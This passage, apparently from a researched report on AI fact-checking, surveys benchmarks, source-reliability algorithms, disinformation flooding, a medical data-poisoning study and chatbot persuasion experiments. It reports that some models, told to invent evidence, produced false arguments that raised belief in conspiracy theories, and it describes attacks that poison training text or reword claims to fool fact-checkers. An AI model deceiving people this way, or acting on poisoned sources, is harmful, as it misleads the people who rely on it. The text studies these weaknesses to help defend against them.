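|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 60% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest errors on the finer scale, equivalent to reversing about one verdict in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. Rothermel and colleagues would call a system acceptable only if its error were less than about half that. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

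Gemini 3 Flash was right 81 percent of the time without searching (first column), even though all the claims were newer than the models' training data. This may be because many false claims are implausible to anyone with good general knowledge. The wording could also have helped. Fact-checkers seldom write about true claims, so the researchers had language models produce most of the acceptable ones by correcting false ones. They found no noticeable advantage on these rewritten claims, but accept that a system might learn to exploit the style.

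Contest systems do worst on claims like the one about emissions, so they are weakest against a liar who uses only correct figures. In 2025 none scored above 10 percent on claims labelled either cherry-picking or not enough evidence. The 2026 winner scored 29 percent on cherry-picking, but the test had only about seven such claims. Because these labels are rare, some teams never used them and lost few points.

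### Why a good score can mislead

The claims used in tests usually come from published fact-checks, so the answer is often already on the web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that GPT models with web search often cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact when tested on political claims. A model that does this may only be repeating a journalist's verdict.

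Looking up earlier fact-checks is more of a problem when testing a system than when using it. False claims tend to recur, and *Attacks by Content* (2025) calls such lookups highly effective, though it says researchers regard them as "cheating". Working fact-checkers also use them. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares an article or post with databases of debunked claims. But a lookup cannot help with a claim that nobody has checked yet.

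Some researchers therefore exclude published fact-checks from the search results. The experiment in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known US fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "fact-check" or "debunk". This left 667 claims with no evidence. The search was basic and used only the first ten results for each claim, so better queries might have found some. Even so, for many claims a professional fact-checker's article may be the only page that brings the evidence together.

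Other pages can also reveal what happened later. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook treated the claim as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, then allowed them again in May 2021 as the idea gained serious attention. A model tested today has information that nobody had in 2020.

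To measure the effect, Lu and Setiawan worked out when the pages in AVeriTeC's evidence appeared. A model was right 78.2 percent of the time when given only pages known to predate the claim, and 84.4 percent when given all of them. They attribute about half of the gain to hindsight. The rest arose because removing undated pages also removed useful older evidence. On a second dataset, of claims about quantities, later pages made almost no difference because there were few of them.

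Blocking pages does not remove what the model learned in training. Lu and Setiawan also gave a model claims without any evidence, then replaced the names in them with placeholders. Overall accuracy fell only from 71 to 68 percent, but the share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42 to 13 percent. For example, it was certain that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, but rejected the claim once the names were replaced. The model may have relied on memory when it saw the names, or it may have rejected the altered claims because a claim about an unnamed country and disease can't be checked. An older model that could not have known the outcomes changed in the opposite direction, which supports the memory explanation.

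Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested whether models depend on the evidence they cite. They asked a model for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A model that relied on the evidence would soon answer "not enough information", but models often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence, or none. The remaining text may sometimes have contained other good evidence, but the models continued to give verdicts even after several rounds of deletion. The verdicts may well have been right, but they did not depend on the evidence cited. Training on pairs of examples, with and without the evidence, reduced the problem.

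Using only new claims, the most obvious remedy, is incomplete, as He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*. They collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each from memory. Depending on the model, 17 to 29 percent of the fact-checks closely matched the evidence in professional fact-checkers' articles. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The rumour was new, but the models could already state from memory that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

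With web search, all six models did better on the claims they could check from memory, by up to 11 points of macro-F1, a score that weights every verdict label equally, however rare. He et al. call these claims contaminated, which seems harsh in the Trump case, since applying an old rule to a new rumour is good fact-checking. These claims may also be easier. Still, performance on them is weak evidence of how a model handles events it knows nothing about.

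The researchers kept the 154 claims that none of the models could check from memory. On these claims, the best macro-F1 was 56 percent and the highest accuracy was 64 percent, below the 68 percent that a program would get by answering "refuted" every time. These results are much worse than the 90 percent on VeriTaS, partly because a fifth of the claims were labeled "not enough evidence", a label that is hard for systems to predict, while VeriTaS contains only claims with a clear answer.

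In the 2026 image contest, however, most systems did better on claims from after January 2025, when one widely used model's training data ended, than on earlier ones. Only 22 claims were that recent. Cao and colleagues suspect the systems did better because evidence about recent events is easier to find.

### When the evidence disagrees

A search often returns pages that contradict one another, and a model may pick one side without mentioning the other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method splits a model's answer into single claims, compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Some earlier methods missed the disagreement because they accepted a claim if any document supported it.

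ConflictScore produces two numbers. The first is the share of claims that have at least one supporting and one contradicting document:

CS-C = claims with documents on both sides / all claims

The second measures how much of the evidence is against the answer. If *D*⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and *D*⁻ the number that contradict it, then

CS-R = average over all claims of *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻)

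If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim contributes 0.25. Lower scores are better on both measures. Careful wording can lower the scores, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. For example, documents that would contradict "everyone should get vaccinated" can count as support for "most people should get vaccinated, with exceptions for some allergies".

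On a test set of 2,293 examples, the method was 93 percent accurate at detecting whether there was a conflict. However, researchers had created many of the contradictions by planting false passages. On questions that people dispute online, the method correctly identified only 84 percent of the cases without conflict.

Liu and colleagues then had three models write reports from conflicting documents. About half of the claims in the reports had evidence on both sides. Telling GPT-5.4 Mini to hedge lowered the share only from 51 to 50 percent, and detailed instructions made another model slightly worse. The scoring may explain part of this. If a report attributes one view to one source and the opposite view to another, each sentence counts as one-sided, even though the report as a whole can be balanced.

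Feeding the detected conflicts back to a model was more useful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 84.9 to 89.0 percent when it reconsidered its answers in light of those conflicts. When it was only told to pay attention to the evidence, it scored 86.8 percent.

The feedback can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing was illegal. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so an error repeated in many documents can outweigh a correct source unless the system also judges which sources are reliable.

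Looking for contradictions would also fail to catch the emissions claim. Accurate documents all agree that emissions fell by 12 percent between 2007 and 2017, and the 1990 figure doesn't contradict this. Cherry-picking misleads by leaving facts out, which a search for contradictions will not detect.

### What a search cannot settle

Failing to find evidence for a claim can be evidence against it. Suppose a search would find a record of a real law 95 percent of the time and would mistakenly appear to find one for an invented law 1 percent of the time. Finding nothing would then be strong evidence that the law does not exist, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05.

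Searching for evidence often can't settle a claim about a private event. Jerry, for example, excused himself from an invitation by inventing a dinner with his mother. A search would be expected to find nothing whether or not the dinner took place, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The right verdict is "not enough evidence," which current systems rarely reach when they should.

Breaking news poses a similar problem in the first hours after an event, when there may be only a few reports, all relying on the same witness. A system that must choose between true and false will have to guess, and even a sensible verdict may need revising, as Facebook found with the laboratory claim.

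Even a perfect check of the emissions claim would not show whether the speaker chose 2007 to mislead people or copied it from a report that happened to start in that year. Sometimes a checker also needs to know the speaker's reasoning to judge the claim itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. The claim makes little sense, and a checker does not know what to look up, until they learn that it rests on the belief that making the vaccines requires a chemical extracted from sharks.

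A claim is hardest to check when the liar controls the records. Before the leaks of 1994, the documents showing what tobacco companies knew about nicotine were in the companies' own files, and an outside search would mostly have found their denials. If a company would publish the same figures whether or not they were true, publishing them is no evidence that they are true (the likelihood ratio is 1). Ten newspaper articles that repeat the figures add no evidence, but a system that counts documents would treat them as ten supporting sources. To settle such a claim, a checker needs an independent measurement, a leak or a court order that opens the files.

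## Can an AI system tell which sources to trust?

A system that cannot check a claim directly can still use the odds rule to calculate how much a source's assertion should change its confidence in the claim. Suppose a source asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The assertion has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, so a system that gave the claim a 50 percent chance beforehand should now give it 73 percent.

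| What the listener has heard | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One source | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Two independent sources | 7.1 to 1 | 88% |
| One source and a site that copies it | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| A speaker who would say it either way | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Two sources are independent if someone who already knows whether the claim is true can't predict one source's report any better after hearing the other's. A site that copies the other source fails this condition, so it adds no evidence.

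A source's silence can count against a claim, just as a failed search can. If the same source could have reported the claim but didn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.7, and the probability falls from 50 to 22 percent. On yes-or-no questions, a source that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, if the listener knows which kind of source it is.

In practice nobody supplies the 0.8 and the 0.3. A system has to estimate them, usually without an answer key.

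### Estimating truth and reliability together

A source's reliability is a *latent variable*, meaning that it cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred from observable data. A system could score each source if it had a list of true answers, or work out which answers are probably true if it had the scores. *Truth-discovery* algorithms start with neither, so they alternate between estimating the answers and estimating the scores. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes many versions, most of which follow the same procedure.

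1. Give every source the same accuracy to begin with, such as 0.8.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
3. Set each source's new accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 needs a model of how sources go wrong. A common one assumes that each question has one true answer and *n* false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A* and each false answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Its support for an answer, compared with any one rival, then has a likelihood ratio of

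*nA* / (1 − *A*)

For an accuracy of 0.8, this is 4 on a yes-or-no question and 40 on a question with ten possible wrong answers. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

In this made-up example, three websites answer five yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is always yes.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
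|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Site B | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Site C | no | no | yes | yes | no |

A simple vote gets question 5 wrong. The algorithm begins the same way. With every site at 0.8, each majority answer gets a probability of 80 percent. But Site A is in the majority four times and the others three times each, so the new accuracies are 0.68 for A and 0.56 for B and C. On question 5, A's "yes" now has a weight of 0.68 / 0.32, or 2.1, while the "no" of B and C has a combined weight of 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.6. "Yes" moves ahead with 57 percent. Further rounds widen the gap until A has a score of 1 and B and C have 0.4, which are their real accuracies on these questions. (Five questions could never justify a score of exactly 1, so the method is also overconfident.)

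### How one copy breaks the method

If we add Site D, which copies every answer from Site C, then after one round C and D score 0.76, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.41. C and D agree on everything, so each raises the other's score. In the second round, the wrong answers to questions 1 and 2 reach 91 percent. The process ends with C and D at 1, A at 0.4, and false answers to three of the five questions. A simple vote would have done better, with one wrong answer and two ties.

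An algorithm can look for copying by counting shared mistakes. Suppose two sites are each 80 percent accurate and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, they will give the same wrong answer to 0.4 percent of the questions. If one copies the other, they will do so on 20 percent, 50 times as often. Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence of copying, since they would occur on 64 percent of the questions without copying and 80 percent with it.

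To detect copying, the algorithm must know which answers are mistakes, but copying makes them harder to identify. Copy detection is also slow. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it can make truth finding take ten to a hundred times as long. A liar can make copying harder to detect by rewording each copy and changing a few unimportant details.

Outside knowledge helps more than further rounds of calculation. In the survey's example, three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians, and two of the three put Barack Obama's in Kenya. According to the survey, truth discovery correctly selects Hawaii, but the table alone could not produce that result. Source 2 is outvoted on Obama in exactly the way that Source 3 is outvoted on George Washington, and the two sources' records otherwise match. An algorithm that started from equal scores and chose Hawaii would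 therefore also have to move Washington's birthplace from Virginia to Maryland. Breaking the tie requires other information, such as a few already verified answers. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of these improves results.

### Scoring the web by its facts

Google's researchers tried the approach on a very large scale. Search engines had long ranked pages partly by PageRank, which mostly measures popularity because it scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) proposed scoring a site by whether its facts were correct, building on a method that Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava had developed in *Integrating Conflicting Data*.

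Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages. Each fact had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained. In one illustration, four pages list Obama as American and two list him as Kenyan, but extraction errors produce twelve records for each nationality. The researchers therefore added a second latent variable, for whether the page actually contained the fact, so that extraction errors would not lower a reliable site's score.

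They scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites, then checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand. They judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off the site's topic, or because the programs had extracted them incorrectly, and none failed for stating falsehoods. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for factual accuracy.

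These results show that a system can measure accuracy separately from popularity, at least for simple facts. They are weaker evidence about deliberate deception. Dong and colleagues had no way to detect copying across billions of pages. The method also assumes that a source is about equally reliable on every subject. A tobacco company's website could earn a high score by correctly stating its address, founding date and directors' names, while being wrong only about nicotine. A patient liar could build up a good record on purpose. Some algorithms in the survey reduce this problem by scoring each source separately on each topic, but this leaves less evidence for each score.

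A source's past accuracy also reflects both its knowledge and its honesty. According to Li and colleagues, one model can treat reliability as the chance that a source states the truth, the chance that it knows the truth and states it, or the chance that it intends to tell the truth. Only the last concerns lying, and it is hard to infer from a record of right and wrong answers.

### What language models do with a source's name

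A language model may have learned something about sources' reputations from its training text, even though it does not run a truth-discovery algorithm when it reads a web page. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) found that larger versions of Google's PaLM-2 agreed more often with professional fact-checkers. Accuracy, averaged equally over true and false claims, rose from 51 percent for the smallest model to 80 percent for the largest. But a model that knows the facts can agree with fact-checkers without using any knowledge of who is reliable.

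Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated the two with an experiment called Learn2Discern. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a named news outlet had given a certain figure, and asked the question again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They chose 132 outlets that varied separately in popularity and reliability, with reliability scores that combined several existing ratings. The experiment covered 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials.

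Models moved only slightly further from their first answer when the outlet was more reliable, so they took little account of reliability. The correlation between reliability and the size of the change was about 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. The correlation with popularity was about twice as large, at 0.07, but still weak.

The table shows results for five of the models. The middle columns are correlations. A positive figure in the "accuracy" column means that the model changed its answer more when the claim was closer to the truth than its first answer was.

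| Model | Change and source reliability | Change and accuracy of the claim | Kept a correct first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures and accepting true ones, but no better at distinguishing good sources from bad. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model detect an implausible figure, while judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not supply.

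Overall, models moved towards the truth in 21 percent of trials and away from it in 22 percent. In another 8 percent they abandoned a correct answer. They handled outside claims best on subjects where their knowledge was already strong, which is unfortunate because people add web search mainly to fill gaps in a model's knowledge.

The size of a change is a rough measure when some answers are percentages and others are populations, because the differences in scale add noise that could hide a real relationship. But the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and distortion. The more reliable outlet produced the larger change in only 51 or 52 percent of these pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

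A second objection is that the experimenters assigned true and false figures to outlets regardless of reliability, so following reputable outlets would not have made a model more accurate in the experiment. The test shows whether models use reputation as people would want them to in ordinary life, and the 299 American users the researchers surveyed wanted models to use it. The prompts also sounded like hearsay, with a user reporting what an outlet had said, but two models behaved much the same when the prompt presented the figure as a verified search result.

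### Rating a source and using the rating

A model might respond weakly to reliability because it rates outlets inaccurately or because it does not act on its own ratings. To find out which, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet before reconsidering their answers. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they were partly accurate but contained many errors. Their correlation with how much the models changed their answers was 0.46. Both failures therefore contribute, and even a model with perfect ratings would often not act on them.

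Asking for a rating first raised the correlation with real reliability from about 0.03 to 0.09. Any developer could easily add this request to a prompt, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found the same gap with complete documents. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters so that no model could already know the answers, then had GPT-4o write about them in the style of various sources. An encyclopedia article might put an invented agency's budget at $11 billion, while fan fiction put it at $9.5 billion. The researchers prompted the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

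When both documents were present, the models usually chose the better one, and those that reasoned at length before answering scored almost perfectly. When the only relevant document was a story or an anonymous rant, the correct answer was "I don't know", but every model gave the unreliable answer more than 35 percent of the time, and most did so almost always. Yet all of them could identify the better sources when asked directly.

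This suggests that models use reliability to choose between answers more than to decide whether to withhold one. The second use matters more for obscure subjects, because an unreliable page may be all that a search finds. Google had this problem in 2024, when its AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. The advice apparently came from a joke on Reddit and an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion.

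Larger models in the same family did not consistently do better on the test, and performance generally fell when Ahdritz and Kleiman used real news articles. They paired Reuters reports with reports on the same events from unreliable sites, then inserted a small contradiction, such as one about the colour of somebody's shirt. The articles in a pair looked alike, which suggests that the models had relied partly on style in the invented documents. Professional disinformation sites imitate the style of news agencies, so the results on real articles better indicate how a model would handle such sites.

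### When the prompt states how reliable the source is

If a prompt states how accurate a source is, a model doesn't need to remember the source's reputation. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". Hints from a dog had nearly the same effect as hints from a friend. In the two models they tested most fully, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average. An increase of 2 would raise an answer's probability from 50 percent to about 88 percent.

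They then declared how often the source was right. With four options, a source that is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random should change the log-odds by

log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

The result is zero when *r* is 25 percent, the accuracy of guessing, and negative below that. Raising the declared accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should add 5.9 to the log-odds, but it added 1.5 in one model and 0.4 in the other. Both models still moved towards the hint when the source's declared accuracy was no better than chance, and even when it was zero. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" also had a small positive effect, enough to raise an answer's probability from 50 to 61 percent. Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its influence but did not remove it.

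The models did move away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer. So they could respond to a negative statement, but they did not work out that a very inaccurate source is evidence against whatever it says. All the models in the study were small, with two to four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), because the researchers needed hundreds of answers to each question. Leading models are much larger and may do better.

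There is some evidence that AI models can tell which sources to trust. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a story about a village where two men forecast the level of a river. The story included a log in which one man had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated new forecasts from 0 to 100, and all six gave higher ratings to forecasts by the more accurate man. If the river was equally likely to rise or fall, the two records would justify a difference of about 40 points. The difference was 41 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 38 for Sonnet, but only 19 for GPT-5 and 16 for Llama-3.3-70B.

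Several of these models can therefore use a source's record when they are given it. They may do poorly in Learn2Discern because they have to recall an outlet's reputation and apply it without a reminder. A search tool could supply the source's record with each page, calculated using Dong and colleagues' method.

The models also gave a good forecasting record more weight for some kinds of explanation than for others. When the two men explained other events in the village, five of the six models still favoured the better forecaster if he proposed a natural cause, such as goats contaminating the water. They gave him almost no extra credit if he blamed spirits. That is reasonable, since skill at forecasting rivers is little evidence of knowledge about spirits. In another test, however, the models rated meaningless New Age sentences as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a physicist,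 and usually did the reverse when the nonsense used the vocabulary of physics. They seemed to be checking whether the speaker suited the subject, which a liar can easily arrange.

None of these experiments included the strongest models released in 2026, so how well those judge sources is unknown.

### Credibility cues and repetition

When a system lacks a source's record, it has to rely on *credibility cues*, features that make a claim seem believable, such as a famous name, a citation or a confident tone. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) reviews 175 papers on detecting such features automatically. They include features of the text, such as emotional appeals and logical fallacies, and of its context, such as the author's history, the web domain's reputation and the number of shares.

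The value of a cue depends on how much harder it is for a liar to produce than for an honest writer. Suppose 80 percent of accurate articles cite a scientific paper and only 20 percent of false ones do, which gives a citation a likelihood ratio of 4. If liars learn that citations raise an article's rating and add them to every article, the ratio falls to 0.8, and a citation becomes weak evidence that the article is false. Domain names and long records are harder to fake, but they can still mislead. Jayson Blair invented parts of his reporting for the New York Times, and a rating of the newspaper would not have exposed him.

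Models respond strongly to some cues about a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 openly available models two tables with conflicting information about an invented person, building or event, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These results are compatible with Learn2Discern, where every source was a news outlet, because a model may distinguish a government agency from a social media user without being able to tell which newspapers are careful.

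A ministry is usually a better source for a birth date than a stranger on social media. But ranking sources this way ignores motive, and some governments lie. Schuster and colleagues themselves point out that interest groups can capture institutions and individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than official sources.

Repetition alone overturned the ranking. When the researchers printed one social media account's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table. The repeated copy shifted the models' preference by about 30 points, almost as much as a second account giving the same information (34 points). When the researchers named two agreeing accounts above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's table. So the models responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many sources supported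 it, which is nearly the opposite of what the testimony calculation requires.

Telling models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore their original preference. It worked better to train a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and also instruct it to consider credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by nearly 80 percent and preserved most of the model's preferences between sources. However, the tables were identical copies, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Articles that repeat a claim in different words would be harder to recognise as copies.

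A false consensus can also lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it otherwise answers correctly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that one model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. With misleading material in the prompt, its accuracy fell to 34 percent. In one case the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, then switched to Jacob Palis when other AI agents in the conversation all gave that name. In further tests, models were more likely to keep their correct answers when they could also answer related questions, because they could use those related facts to check what the other agents said.

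### Falsehoods published for machines

Anyone who wants to exploit these weaknesses can publish the same falsehood many times. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated in 2025 that the network was producing more than three million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the research group suggested that the articles might be intended for the programs that collect text for search engines and language models.

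NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers. Its broader audit in August 2025 found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Part of the increase may therefore come from chatbots searching the web for recent news they had once refused to discuss.

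Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) concluded instead, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, that chatbots repeated the network's claims mainly because a search found little else. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. In most of the answers that referred to those sites, the chatbot warned that the source was disputed or unverified. The references tended to appear when a question concerned a narrow subject that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

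The two sets of figures are hard to compare because NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions and requests written as if by someone who wanted to spread the claim, which makes repetition more likely. Both studies also used only a small number of claims. The two explanations can both be true, since publishing many articles has the most effect where no other coverage competes with them, but they suggest different remedies. If volume is the main cause, search tools should remove copies and block known networks. If gaps in coverage are the main cause, another network can fill the gap after one is blocked, so it would help more to publish reliable coverage or to have chatbots say that they found none.

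Falsehoods can also enter a model through its training text, where no search result or link shows their origin. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of the training text with false statements about vaccines. The resulting model produced about 5 percent more harmful medical content than one trained on the original text. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer could not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

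The models were small by commercial standards, and later training might weaken or remove the effect in a finished chatbot. As a partial defence, the researchers compared the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases, and caught about 92 percent of the passages that contained harmful content. This check does not depend on who made a claim or how many pages repeat it, so flooding the web with copies would not defeat it. It works only where experts have already built such a database and nobody has tampered with it.

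## Does persuasive argument mislead machines, and does debate correct it?

A well-argued falsehood can spread even without many copies or a respectable source. By the odds rule, a convincing argument should raise confidence in a claim only if convincing arguments are easier to make for true claims than for false ones. Researchers can test this fairly easily with chatbots by telling the same model to argue for either side and measuring how much listeners' beliefs change.

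### Persuading people of true and false claims

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the most hopeful evidence. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their reasons for believing it to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence that addressed those reasons. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. The dialogues reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true and none false.

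In June 2026 Science, which published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data record of September 2026 covers 2,044 believers and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

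The finding looks sound, but it shows only that true arguments can persuade. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested false ones too. The study asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The 1.5-point difference between the two effects could easily be chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards gave much the same result.

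If a chatbot moves people about as far towards falsehoods as towards truths, the fact that it convinced someone is almost no evidence that its claim is true (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Very large changes of mind may be an exception. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for a theory. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, and few listeners move that far.

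*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots made. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

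The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying many apparent facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Most of the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, as the table shows.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | −16 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (78% to 62%) |
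| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that makes 25 factual claims in a conversation may run out of true ones that help its case.

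So very persuasive text is not reliable evidence of lying either. Overall, about 81 percent of the chatbots' claims were accurate, and the believers in the 2024 experiment changed their minds after hearing claims that were almost all true.

### When the speaker must use only true statements

In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguing against a conspiracy theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6. Part of the difference arose because the model did not promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

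In the remaining conversations it misled people with true statements, much as William Campbell did when he cited the Surgeon General's report on smokers who quit. It picked out suggestive facts and left out their context. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. A fact-checker that examines one sentence at a time would pass nearly all of those claims.

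The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where it was told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. Truth had an advantage with GPT-5.2 because of how the model behaved, which its developer can influence, and the listeners were no better at resisting falsehoods.

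### Persuasive wording and fact-checking models

A fact-checking model could in principle ignore rhetoric and compare the claim with the evidence. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues at the University of Sheffield tested whether models do this in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026). They took claims from FEVER and a similar dataset based on Wikipedia, and had a language model reword them persuasively without changing whether they were true. They then gave models trained for fact-checking both versions and the correct evidence, so that errors could not be due to a failed search.

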